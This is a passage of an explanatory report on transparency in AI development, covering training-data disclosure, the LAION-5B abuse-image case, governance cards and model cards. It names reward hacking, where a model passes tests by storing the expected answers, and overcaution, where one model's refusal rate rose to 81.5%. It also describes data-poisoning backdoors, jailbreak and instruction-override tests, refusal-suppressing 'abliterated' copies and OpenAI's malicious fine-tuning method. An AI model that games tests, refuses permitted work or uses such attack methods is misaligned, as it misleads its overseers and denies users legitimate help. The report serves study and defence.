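Published data also helps outsiders to interpret benchmark scores. Train-test overlap is the share of a benchmark's questions that also occur in the training data:

overlap = (test questions found in the training data) ÷ (all test questions).

Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions and a search finds 30 of them, or 15%, in the training data. The next step is to score the model separately on those 30 questions and the other 170.

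| | Questions | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found in the training data | 30 | 27 | 90% |
| Not found | 170 | 102 | 60% |
| Whole benchmark | 200 | 129 | 64.5% |

The developer would report 64.5%, but 60% is a better estimate of how well the model handles new questions of this kind. This comparison needs care, because the 30 questions may be on the web because they are well known, and they may also be easier.

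The measured overlap depends heavily on what counts as a match. Dodge and colleagues counted only identical text, ignoring capitals and punctuation, so their method would miss a reworded question. They found that C4 contained 53.6% of the sentences in the test set of QNLI, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell if a sentence answers a question, but only 1.8% of the questions. The sentences come from Wikipedia, so many were bound to be in C4. A developer could truthfully report an overlap of over half or under 2%, depending on which part it counted. Overlap matters more when the answers are in the data too. For example, XSum tests whether a model can summarise a news article in one sentence, and C4 contained 15.5% of the correct summaries.

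Elazar and colleagues checked 82 benchmarks against four corpora, counting a test question as present only if all its parts appeared in one document. They found little or no trace of 67 benchmarks, but RedPajama contained every test question from COPA, a benchmark of reasoning about cause and effect. These figures date from 2021 and 2023 and don't cover the benchmarks or the much larger corpora that developers use now.

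Few developers have published figures on the overlap between their training and test data. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found overlap information for nine of 30 models. Four of the nine had openly licensed training data, so anyone could calculate the overlap, and the developers of the other five had published statistics and their method. Without DeepSeek's training data, for example, outsiders cannot check whether overlap explains why its V4 Pro kept up with American models on a public science benchmark but not on CAISI's private PortBench.

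### The abuse images in LAION-5B

*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, December 2023) reported child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in LAION-5B, a public dataset. Stability AI had used parts of the dataset to train its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Thiel compared hashes of the dataset's images with hashes of known abuse images. He also used classifiers and searched for pictures resembling the ones already found, which turned up new candidates for outside organisations to verify. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers never viewed the images. They reported matches to child-protection organisations in the US and Canada, and the Canadian one confirmed them where it could.

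LAION withdrew the dataset that month and pointed out in a statement that it had developed and published its own filters (LAION, 2023). The following August it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, and described the work in LAION (2024). Child-protection organisations had supplied about 16 million hashes of known material. LAION compared them with the hashes it had computed in 2023, so its staff did not have to open any of the links. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that the Stanford report had identified as live. Many of the others were probably dead by then. LAION concluded that filters alone cannot keep such material out of data on this scale, and advised others to use hash lists as well. These lists cover only images already known to the organisations, so the new version may still link to others.

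The case supports publication, since Thiel could not have run this search on a private dataset. It also shows that correcting a dataset achieves little once others have copied it. Fortune (2023) reported that Thiel's group called on anyone with training sets built from LAION-5B to delete or clean them, and on websites to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion. Neither LAION nor Stanford could enforce these requests.

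LAION complained that it had heard about the report from Bloomberg the day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. Computer-security researchers usually tell a developer about a flaw privately and give it time to fix the flaw before publishing, which Hall and colleagues call coordinated disclosure. An earlier private warning would have let LAION withdraw the list sooner.

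The dataset could not show what LAION had known before the report. Evidence of that came from the organisation's public chat server, where its leaders had acknowledged that abuse images might have got into their datasets, according to 404 Media. A later 404 Media article quotes a reply to a researcher who had asked about illegal content in LAION-5B: "there's no guarantee all of them are out". LAION had recognised the risk and published anyway. If a company held the same conversation on a private server, outsiders would have no way to know that it had recognised the risk.

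### What the data leaves out

A corpus contains the documents that survived selection, but not the reasons for selecting them. The word list behind the C4 filter was first made to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues could use the data to measure the filter's effect on African American English, but not to learn whether anyone had considered that effect beforehand or would have accepted the loss. A web page also does not record whether its author agreed to the use of the text.

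Post-training data makes up less than 0.04% of the tokens for OLMo's largest model, but it strongly affects how the model treats users. A file of human preferences shows which of two answers an annotator chose. It does not normally include the annotator's instructions or pay, or the cases where annotators disagreed and a manager decided.

Data from reinforcement learning is even less complete. In this kind of training, the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and the developer's software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose the task is to write a program that passes ten tests. If the model passes by storing the ten expected answers, training will make it more likely to do so again. The published task alone would not reveal this, and an outsider would need the scoring program and a record of the model's attempts to see what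 it learned. Zingg and colleagues count these training environments as part of open data, along with information on how the developer generated any machine-written text, though the model that wrote the text may be closed.

Some of the missing information can go in a datasheet, a document that a dataset's creators write to accompany it. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed questions in seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. It recommends that creators read the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans. The answers include who funded the work, how the data collectors were paid, whether anyone conducted an ethical review, and whether the people in the data gave consent.

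The datasheet in the paper *LAION-5B* is unusually frank on these points. The University of Washington's human subjects research office told LAION that the project needed no ethics review, because the data was public and the researchers did not intervene with the people in it. Reviewers for the NeurIPS conference found no serious ethical issues. LAION did not notify any of the people depicted. It treated a website's permission for automated collection as consent, but conceded that people in the photographs might never have agreed to the upload. Unpaid volunteers did the work. The datasheet warns against using the dataset as it stands to build any production model. Stability AI, one of the dataset's two sponsors, nonetheless offered the public a model trained on parts of it, and the datasheet does not show how much the company filtered those parts first.

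Nobody could have found these answers by searching the images. But the ethics reviewers had approved a dataset with links to images of child abuse, so knowing that a review took place does little to show that it was thorough. Creators write their own datasheets, and nobody checks the answers. Elazar and colleagues note that many of the questions suit small, labelled datasets better than text from the whole web, where the creators often cannot say who wrote a document. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) proposes adding questions about security. Even a complete datasheet covers only the data, so it would not explain how a developer tested the finished model or who approved its release.

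### Why developers withhold data

Most developers of open-weight models keep their training data private, and Zingg and colleagues, surveying the field in October 2026, found no notable closed-weight model with public data. Copyright gives developers a strong motive for secrecy, because anyone can search a public corpus for a protected book, while an author suing over a private corpus must first prove that the book is in it. Zingg and colleagues report that legal uncertainty has already reduced the amount of training data that developers publish. Secrecy does not make the copying any more lawful, and researchers have extracted text from closed models too, but it makes it harder for authors to find out whether their books were used. A developer that publishes its data takes a legal risk that a rival using the same books secretly largely avoids, so appeals to openness are unlikely to change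 much while the law is unsettled.

The privacy argument deserves more weight, because publishing a corpus like mC4-en puts millions of people's contact details in one searchable file. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a tool like theirs makes such details easier to find. Defenders of publication can answer that the model may reveal the same details anyway, and that people can't ask for the removal of information they don't know about. LAION offers a search tool and a form so that people can find their details and request removal, but no one can recall copies that others have already downloaded. LAION now asks those who want the cleaned dataset to state their affiliation and agree to conditions, which reduces exposure and still allows research.

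Developers also compete on data. High-quality private text improves a model, and its owners rarely let developers publish it. NVIDIA, for example, released most of the data for its Nemotron 3 models but held back some that it had no right to redistribute. Competition and licensing are good reasons to keep such text from rivals, but weaker reasons to keep it from an auditor bound by confidentiality.

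Publishing training data can also help attackers. Safety training often works less well in languages that are rare in the data, and attackers can use a public corpus to see which ones to try. They could also find these languages by trial and error, so secrecy gives limited protection. Yet defenders gain less from public data than from public code. A few planted documents can be enough to give a model a hidden trigger, and Zingg and colleagues report that attackers can disguise these documents too well for a search to find them reliably.

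None of these arguments justifies withholding overlap statistics, which reveal no one's text or phone number. Zhang and colleagues ask developers to publish either such statistics or the training data whenever they report scores on public benchmarks. Liu and colleagues note that any company can run their tracing tool on its own model, since only the company needs access to the training data, although showing users the matching documents would expose parts of it. If a developer published only the statistics, it would still decide what counts as a match, and outsiders would have to trust its figures unless it let an auditor repeat the calculation.

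## Fully open models and the governance records published with them

With a fully open model, outsiders can calculate statistics about the training data themselves instead of having to trust the developer's figures. Zingg and colleagues list 13 examples as of October 2026, including Ai2's OLMo series, the Swiss model family Apertus 1.5, and StarCoder2 from the BigCode research project. The researchers argue, however, that no outsider can confirm that the published weights came from the published data and code. Some of these projects have also published accounts of how they made their decisions, which is information that model files don't contain.

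### Why retraining cannot settle the matter

Reproducible builds let anyone check whether an open-source program came from its source code. The person checking compiles the code again and compares the result, bit by bit, with the copy that the developer distributes.

Training a language model twice on the same data with the same code normally gives different weights. One reason is that computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. In a common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because rounding removes the 1, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. The processors in a training run do not always combine their results in the same order, and small differences grow as training continues. A developer may therefore have been honest even if a retrained model doesn't match the published one.

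Retraining also takes a lot of computing time and electricity. The developers of Apertus 1.5, led by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS, made its two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, by continuing to train the earlier Apertus 1.0 models. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* that this stage took about 2 million processor-hours and 1.1 gigawatt-hours of electricity. The estimate excludes post-training and the roughly 5 gigawatt-hours already used for the original models.

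A few planted documents in the training data can give a model a hidden trigger, or backdoor. Someone who knew that the published data was genuine would still have to search it for those documents, and Apertus 1.0 was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Zingg and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that some backdoors are undetectable even with the weights. If someone found planted text, the developer could plausibly say that a stranger had put it on the web before anyone collected it.

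Honest developers can also fail to trace a behaviour to its source. The Apertus 1.5 models sometimes claim that another company created them, especially in languages with little training data. Xu and colleagues had access to all the data, but when they checked the post-training data they found no text that gave the models another provider's identity. They could not identify the cause and suspect text written by other models, because a model can pick up traits from such text even when it doesn't explicitly mention them.

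### Four ways to verify training

Researchers have proposed four ways to verify training without repeating all of it. In proof-of-learning, the developer saves checkpoints and records which data it used between them. A checker restarts training from one checkpoint, runs it as far as the next, and compares the resulting weights W′ with the saved weights W. The checker accepts the record if

distance(W′, W) ≤ ε.

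The tolerance ε has to be above zero because even an honest developer's reruns differ slightly, and a dishonest developer can try to build a false record that stays within ε. Zingg and colleagues consider the method too fragile to rely on.

A zero-knowledge proof of training would be stronger. It applies the technique that Kroll and colleagues proposed for automated decisions, and would show that a committed dataset and program produced the committed weights. The checker would not have to rerun the training or see the data. But producing such a proof takes too much computation to be practical for the developer.

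Verifiable training controls the sources of randomness, such as rounding, so that a rerun can reproduce the original result. It has worked for models with about one billion weights, but it is not yet efficient enough for the largest models. The checker also still has to do a lot of computing.

Attested training relies on special hardware:

1. The developer runs the training code in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that is designed to resist tampering even by the machine's owner.
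2. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the code and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified.
3. The training code adds hashes of the data it reads and the weights it produces to a signed report.
4. A user checks the signatures and compares the hashes with the published files.

If the developer changes the code or data, the report no longer matches them. Users have to trust the chip manufacturer instead of the developer, and trust that nobody can break into the protected environment. Researchers have so far shown the method working only for fine-tuning and small models, although newer processors may remove this limit. The method gives the public full assurance only for open models, because users need the files to compare the hashes.

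Zingg and colleagues suggest a further safeguard, similar to the public dice in Kroll's visa lottery. The developer publishes a hash of its dataset before training, and a public source of random numbers then determines which documents the model learns from and in what order. A dishonest developer might have to plant more documents to get the same effect, and these would be easier to find. But users could not confirm that the developer had followed the random selection.

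All these methods deal with training. Hardware could in principle also sign the record of a safety test, since a test is a computation, but the signed record would not show why the developer released the model after seeing the result.

### Comparing open models with software

Zingg and colleagues compare how much users must trust a closed model, a fully open model and open-source software when the developer might be dishonest. The table summarizes their comparison.

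| | Closed model | Fully open model | Open-source software |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users must trust | The service runs the advertised model, the developer trained it safely, and updates will not change its behaviour | The weights came from the published data and code, and the data hides no backdoor | Little in principle; in practice, the build tools, outside components and quality of review |
| What users can check | Responses to prompts, and benchmark scores | The same, plus file hashes, code, data, activations and parts of the training run | The source code, and whether it produces the distributed program |
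| What a dishonest developer must get past | Users' complaints, safety evaluations and any audits the law requires | The same, plus inspection of the data, code and weights | Code reviewers, tests and scans of the build process |

They conclude that openness does not remove the need to trust an AI developer the way it largely can with software. Their comparison also shows that a dishonest developer has to hide more when its model is open. How much harder this makes deception depends on the partial checks, especially retraining part of the model.

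Suppose a training run has 100 stretches between checkpoints and the developer has falsified the records for ten of them. A checker who reruns ten stretches at random has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of picking at least one with falsified records. If the developer falsified the records for only one stretch, the chance is 10%. Even if the checker picks a falsified stretch, a few planted documents might change the weights by less than the tolerance.

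Some laboratories have enough computing power to repeat part of a model's training. One short stage of the smaller Apertus 1.5 model, which taught it to handle longer texts, took about 6,000 processor-hours, less than 3% of the total for the main stages of its continued training. But a faithful rerun also needs the optimiser state, the running averages that training software uses to decide how far to adjust each weight. The optimiser state makes up about 90% of a full checkpoint, so the Apertus developers kept it only at the boundaries between training phases. A checker who started anywhere else would get different results even if everything else matched.

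Partial checks could therefore catch a developer that published the wrong dataset, but probably not one that hid a few documents. Zingg and colleagues make a strong case that open files give little protection against this kind of sabotage. Their argument matters less for honest mistakes, which researchers can find without suspecting the developer of deception. For example, they discovered that C4's filter removed a large share of text in African American English and that LAION's dataset contained links to abuse images.

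The same gap affects private audits. Zingg and colleagues point out that a closed developer could show a government auditor its data and code without publishing them, and allow unannounced checks. However, the auditor might approve data and code that the developer never used for the model it sells.

### BigCode's governance card

BigCode, a research project led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, released the code-writing model StarCoder in May 2023. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) describes how the project was organised and how it handled data, consent and licensing. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), the paper on the next model, presents the card as an example for later open projects.

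The card is most informative about ethics. StarCoder's training data, The Stack, came from public code on GitHub. The project included only code whose licence allowed reuse without naming the author, because it could not guarantee that the model would credit anyone. Programmers could look up their own code with an online tool and ask for its removal. Forty-four people had asked by the time the project prepared StarCoder's data.

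The project also held interviews and workshops with 50 people, and none of those interviewed wanted to withdraw their code. This is weak evidence of consent because the participants came mainly from North America and Europe, and many programmers whose code was in The Stack had probably never heard of the tool. Some who opted out said the project should have asked permission first. Hughes and colleagues also acknowledge that removing someone's code may leave copies in other people's projects.

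To remove personal information from the data, BigCode hired 1,399 crowdworkers in 35 countries to mark names, passwords and similar details in samples of code. It ruled out most annotation companies because they would not give enough information or guarantees about workers' pay. It set an hourly rate that was above the US federal minimum wage in dollars and had the same purchasing power as the highest state minimum wage, then $16.50. Hugging Face paid the workers $39,000 in total. No one could have learned these details from the weights or the training data.

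The card lists the steering committee's two leaders and notes that the committee settled disputes the working groups could not. It does not record who approved StarCoder's release or whether anyone objected.

The card has even less on safety. Hughes and colleagues list malware and insecure code among the dangers of code-writing models, and the licence forbids certain uses. But the card contains no red-teaming results, so readers cannot tell how readily StarCoder wrote malware on request. The detector for personal information also missed some items, and the card doesn't state how much leakage the project would have accepted.

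The card gives a dated history of the project's datasets and models. It estimates that the two companies' staff contributed the equivalent of six full-time employees throughout the project, and that training StarCoder's base model emitted 16.68 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The project also shared live charts from the training of its first models, so outsiders could follow much of the technical work as it happened. The card has no comparable account of how staff used the finished model.

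### Ai2's OLMo models

Ai2 announced OLMo in May 2023 so that researchers could study every part of a language model's development, according to *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper on fully open search systems. The first models followed in February 2024, and new generations came out in November 2024 and November 2025. Ai2's paper *Olmo 3* describes the third generation as a release of the "entire model flow" that can be traced back to the training data.

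The newest release, on 30 November 2026, is a suite of five small base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* lists intermediate checkpoints, training code and evaluations among the published materials. These are meant for studying how language models learn on modest hardware.

The evaluations can help show which tests Ai2 ran. Researchers can use the checkpoints to trace part of the model's history inside the institute, such as when it acquired a skill. Neither checkpoints nor training code can show what risk Ai2 accepted, who approved the release or what ethical review took place.

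This may matter less for such small models. They are unlikely to help much with a dangerous project, and as base models they were not trained to refuse requests, so red-teamers would have few refusals to overcome. Ai2 could reasonably have decided that a short safety review was enough, but the technical files would look the same if there had been no review.

Outsiders can supply some test results. Xu and colleagues tested OLMo 3 7B on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that includes jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals). The requests succeeded 21.0% of the time, compared with 26.5% for the smaller Apertus 1.5 model and 1.6% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B. These figures describe the models and come from a rival developer, so they do not show what Ai2 knew when it released OLMo 3.

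### The Apertus 1.5 release record

The technical report on Apertus 1.5 has a chapter on the release and an appendix on the pre-release safety review. Together they cover more of the six questions than BigCode's card does.

Xu and colleagues describe automated benchmarks and manual tests. The developers used only three of the safety benchmarks to guide the model's development and held back the others, so the models had not been tuned to do well on those. For the manual tests, the team tried each release candidate in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. It also made "abliterated" copies, with the weights edited to suppress refusals, because anyone who downloads an open model can do the same. These copies show what the model can do when it does not refuse.

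The report also lists gaps in the team's testing. The team did not finish adding a benchmark on people's relationships with AI in time, tested suicide and self-harm only partially, and did not specifically test financial, legal or electoral advice. Listing these gaps is useful because a list of completed tests alone can make a review look more thorough than it was.

The red-teaming section includes unfavourable results. The smaller model complied with 1.3% of direct harmful requests in HarmBench, but with 31.5% of human-written jailbreaks. In tests on chemical and other indiscriminate weapons, the abliterated copies produced realistic-looking recipes. The team judged that none contained enough information to build a weapon at home or added to what is already on the web. The models usually warned users about harmful health advice, but not consistently in Serbian.

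Three outside organisations had early access: the security company Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, the defence ministry's Cyber-Defence Campus, and Spiez Laboratory, a federal institute that was to assess the weapons risk. The appendix summarises Orange's conclusion that the model was of limited use for hacking. It does not report separately what Spiez found.

Xu and colleagues say that "every claim in this report can therefore be traced to released artifacts". That may be true of the training, but it is not true of the manual safety review. The team provides the full review only on request and has kept the test criteria private because they could help people with bad intentions. This is a good reason to withhold weapons tests, but it is less convincing for tests of health advice or defamation, where the questions are unlikely to be dangerous.

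The report explains much of the reasoning behind the accepted risks. A single risk could block the release if it was both likely and severe. The team did not test whether the model could help make biological weapons, because its imagined attacker worked at home and would lack the equipment. It accepted the hacking results partly because other common open-weight models were more capable, and the weakness on health advice partly because other models did worse. These comparisons are relevant, since a malicious user would probably choose the most helpful model available, but they make a weak standard, because a developer can justify more dangerous releases as its competitors' models become more dangerous. Xu and colleagues give no fixed numerical risk threshold.

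The developers also accepted more unnecessary refusals. On a set of hard but mostly harmless requests, the smaller model's refusal rate rose from 3.6% after its first stage of post-training to 81.5% at release. Some of those requests deserve a refusal, so the final figure overstates the problem, but the model did become much more cautious.

According to the appendix, the safety and security lead made a recommendation to inform the decision on whether to release. The appendix does not name the person or group that made the decision, or record whether anyone disagreed.

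Much of the ethical material concerns the model's values and data. The developers published a charter of principles for the models to follow and the method they used to train the smaller model on it, so users who disagree with a principle can change it and retrain. They also excluded from the training data websites whose owners had opted out of data collection, including from older copies of the web. The release chapter does not describe a review by an independent ethics board.

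The report is unusually open about problems inside the project. While downloading images from the web, the team's software repeatedly contacted addresses on security blacklists. Internet providers then blocked an address that the supercomputing centre shared with unrelated scientific projects. The team stopped collecting data until it had built a better filter. A month before release, 15 organisations tried the models. One of them, OnPrem.ai, found that a faulty setting let the larger model invent the results of software tools it had called. The published models include the correction.

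People who download the final models from Hugging Face must first accept a use policy, and the developers can contact them about updates. Zingg and colleagues write that open models have no established way to deliver corrections to people who run their own copies, and this arrangement partly addresses that problem. People who get the model elsewhere may never hear about an update, and no one is required to install one.

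### What the openness standards ask for

Definitions of full openness differ mainly in what they require of the data and of any earlier model the system was built on. *Project Greenhouse* excludes DR Tulu, a research system with a published training process, because its developers built it on an open-weight model whose original data is not fully available. Xu and colleagues require published values as well as the usual weights, data, code and training settings. The label also has legal consequences because EU law relaxes some duties for open-source models.

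The Model Openness Framework, which White, Haddad and colleagues proposed in 2024, sorts releases into three classes. The lowest requires the model's architecture and final weights, evaluation results, and documentation that includes a model card and a description of the data. The middle class adds the code for training, running and evaluating the model. The highest adds the training data, the code that prepared it, a research paper and intermediate checkpoints.

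The Open Source AI Definition, published by the Open Source Initiative in the same year, is a single test. Users must be free to use, study, modify and share the system. The developer must provide the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one. The developer does not have to publish all the data. Zingg and colleagues reject such looser definitions of open data as insufficient.

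Neither standard requires a developer to publish red-teaming results or a record of who approved the release. A developer could include red-teaming in the framework's evaluation results and model card, but ordinary benchmark scores also meet the requirement. BigCode and the Apertus team documented more than either standard requires, but another developer could publish every file in the framework's highest class without describing any safety decisions.

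## Model cards and open-weight releases

Even the lowest class of the Model Openness Framework requires a model card, a structured document in which the developer states a model's intended uses, test results and limits. A card can include information that weights and training data cannot, such as the reasons for a release. But the original template covers little of this information, and many developers leave much of the template blank.

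### The original template

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that every released model come with a model card, one or two pages long and divided into nine sections. The proposal followed a series of failures in commercial software. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that face-recognition systems did not detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that such systems made more errors on some groups, such as darker-skinned women. Companies had been selling models with almost no information about how well they worked or for whom.

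| Section | What the developer should state |
|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model and when, its version and type, its licence, and where to send questions |
| Intended use | The uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses that are out of scope |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and surroundings that could affect the model's accuracy |
| Metrics | The measures of performance, the reasons for choosing them, and any cut-off score |
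| Evaluation data | The test datasets, the reasons for choosing them, and how the developer processed them |
| Training data | The same details where possible, or at least how the data is distributed over groups |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, and steps taken to reduce them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Other concerns, such as groups missing from the tests |

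The intended readers included engineers choosing between models, organisations thinking of adopting one, policymakers, and people affected by a model's decisions, who might use the card to seek a remedy. The last group may be the hardest to reach, since a rejected job applicant, for example, may not know which model assessed the application. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) notes a concern that such documents suit practitioners and regulators better than the people a model affects.

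In the proposal, Mitchell and colleagues mainly called for separate results for each group of people and for combinations of groups. They explain the need for combinations with a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company could not have done this because it hired many women and many Black people. But the women it hired were white secretaries, and the Black people were male factory workers. Similarly, a model can score well for women overall and for Black people overall but poorly for Black women.

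The template also asks developers to explain which kinds of error they measured. A model that answers yes or no can be wrong in two ways, and each can be expressed as a share of two different totals:

- false positive rate = wrong "yes" answers ÷ all cases where the truth is no
- false negative rate = wrong "no" answers ÷ all cases where the truth is yes
- false discovery rate = wrong "yes" answers ÷ all "yes" answers
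- false omission rate = wrong "no" answers ÷ all "no" answers

One of the paper's two sample cards describes a model that detects smiles in photographs. Its false discovery rate, the share of its smile labels that were wrong, was much higher for older men than for other groups. Its false negative rate, the share of real smiles it missed, was higher for men as a whole. A single accuracy figure would have hidden both problems. Which error matters more depends on a person's role, since the operator of a surveillance system wants few missed suspects while the people it watches want few false alarms.

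The other sample card covers a model that scores online comments for toxicity. Version 1 performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 treated such comments much more evenly. Some users had noticed the fault in the first version. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a card at each launch might have helped the developers find it earlier.

The template covers much less about how a developer decided to release a model. According to the paper, a card should accompany a model after "careful review" has found that the foreseeable benefits outweigh the foreseeable risks. None of the nine sections covers who carried out that review, what evidence they read or whether anyone disagreed. The ethics section covers how likely and how serious the possible harms are, but not how much risk the developer was willing to accept. Developers are also invited to mention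 a review by an external board there, "if possible". The paper recommends adversarial testing as a separate tool, but the card doesn't have to include the results or describe how the developer's own staff use the model.

These omissions made sense for smile detectors and comment filters, which pose little danger before release. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on its writers' honesty, and they doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards well enough to prevent misleading ones.

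### What developers filled in

Hugging Face adopted model cards and provided its own template. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues examined the 74,970 models on the site on 1 October 2022. Only 32,111, about 43%, had a card, but these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used a keyword-search program to identify the sections in each card.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
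|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had built the model and left out how well it worked. The training section was becoming more common, while most of the others were becoming rarer. These trends come from a keyword search, which can show whether a section existed but not how good it was. When developers reported test results, they tended to give one score for a whole test set, although the main point of the original proposal had been to report results separately for each group. The average card had 191 words, less than half the average for the 100 most popular models.

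The environmental section was the exception because two tools that build models automatically also write part of the card. About 85% of these sections matched the tools' standard text. Software can evidently get a section filled in where guidelines have failed. This works for quantities that a computer can record, such as electricity use, but no such tool could determine why a developer thought a model was safe to release.

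Liang and colleagues also tested whether better cards attract more users. They chose 42 popular models with no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote a new card for each, spending about 40 minutes and 600 words on it. The team uploaded 26 cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 in the next, then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. To allow for general changes in traffic, it tracked 92 similar models whose cards it left alone, and calculated

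effect = (change in downloads with new cards) − (change in downloads without new cards).

In the second batch, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads of the comparison models did not change significantly. In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2% with new cards and 2.4% without, so the cards had no visible effect. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is not very convincing, because the holiday fell on 24 November, within three weeks after both uploads. With so few models, the difference between the batches may be due to chance. Downloads are also a poor measure of a card's usefulness, since a good card should sometimes lead a reader not to use the model.

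These counts are now four years old. François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, write that Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, and that most have some documentation of their strengths, limitations and appropriate uses. If so, both the number of cards and the share of models that have one have grown. But this is a general remark without counts for each section of the cards, so it does not show how much more often developers report limitations than they did in 2022.

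### OpenAI's card for gpt-oss

OpenAI published a much fuller card for gpt-oss, two open-weight models it released in August 2025. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion weights and the smaller has 21 billion. OpenAI publishes system cards for its hosted models, and these also describe the safeguards around the model. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that it is called a model card because other companies would build gpt-oss into their own systems and make their own decisions about safety, so OpenAI could describe only the model.

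The card contains ordinary safety tests of the models as released, including some unfavourable results. Companies that build on a model usually give it standing instructions, which users should not be able to override. In one test, a user tried to make the model say "access granted" when its instructions forbade this. The larger gpt-oss model resisted 78.0% of the time and the smaller one 63.9%, compared with 91.7% for OpenAI's hosted model o4-mini. A company that relies on such instructions is therefore likely to see more failures with gpt-oss than with o4-mini. OpenAI did not know why the gpt-oss models did worse, and pointed out that users of the weights could train the models further to make them more robust.

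The 2018 proposal centred on reporting results by group, but the card does this mainly for languages. On a translated set of exam questions, the larger model scored 84.6% in French and 62.4% in Yoruba at its highest reasoning setting. For BBQ, a test of social bias, the card gives two averages for each model and doesn't break them down by the groups the questions concern. OpenAI describes the training data only as trillions of tokens of text, filtered to remove some harmful material, with an emphasis on science, coding and general knowledge.

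#### Retraining the model to do harm

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train away its refusals, so OpenAI also tested what a capable attacker could turn gpt-oss into. OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, defines a "High" capability level in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI's ability to improve itself. The released version of gpt-oss-120b did not reach that level in any of them. OpenAI then retrained copies of the model for the first two areas, where it thought further training might make a difference.

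The company imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, specialist data and a large computing budget. It used reinforcement learning in two steps:

1. It rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which removed its refusals.
2. It trained the model to be better at the dangerous task. For biology, this meant practice in searching the web and data from human experts. For hacking, it meant practice on "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

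*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning. It is a harder test than removing refusals alone, because the second step can add skills the original model lacked. OpenAI did not release the retrained copies. Outsiders can retrain the public weights themselves, but they may not have expert data or training software as good as OpenAI's.

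The biology results depended on the test. On multiple-choice questions about laboratory know-how, every model tested scored above 63%, the 80th-percentile score among the experts who took the test. On ProtocolQA, a set of 108 questions that ask what went wrong in a laboratory procedure, every model scored below the median expert's 42%. OpenAI also built a new test from 52 procedures that scientists had used themselves, altered so that the answers would not be online. Every model scored below that test's threshold of 36.4%. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss-120b had strong textbook knowledge of biology but was not good enough at correcting faulty experiments to count as High.

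For hacking, OpenAI ran each exercise 16 times and reported "pass@12", the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. If *c* of the 16 runs succeed, the usual estimate is

pass@12 = 1 − C(16 − c, 12) ÷ C(16, 12),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A single success in 16 runs gives 75%. This generous measure is appropriate for a task where an attacker can keep trying. The retrained model came within three percentage points of OpenAI's o3 on the professional-level exercises. OpenAI also used five simulated networks, and no model broke into any of them as required, even with hints. It judged both o3 and the retrained gpt-oss to be below High.

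#### The comparison with other open models

OpenAI also examined whether gpt-oss would give attackers much help with biology that they could not already get from other open-weight models. It first compared the retrained model with DeepSeek R1-0528, the best open alternative at the time. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested both and found that gpt-oss generally did better. Two more Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out during the assessment. In OpenAI's own tests, they performed close to the retrained gpt-oss on most measures, and OpenAI concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do.

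The comparison was in one respect unfavourable to OpenAI's case, because the company had retrained gpt-oss to do harm and given it web access, while on at least some of the tests the rival models had neither advantage. Those models might have performed even better if they had been retrained too. But the independent evidence covered only the older rival, so readers have to rely on OpenAI for the newer ones. Wallace and colleagues are also slightly more cautious than the card, writing that gpt-oss "may marginally increase" biological capabilities among open models.

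Such a comparison can change quickly. The same model would have looked like a clearer advance if OpenAI had finished its assessment a few weeks earlier. Like the Apertus team's comparisons with other open models, the comparison also ignores the risk that accumulates over many releases.

#### The reviewers' recommendations

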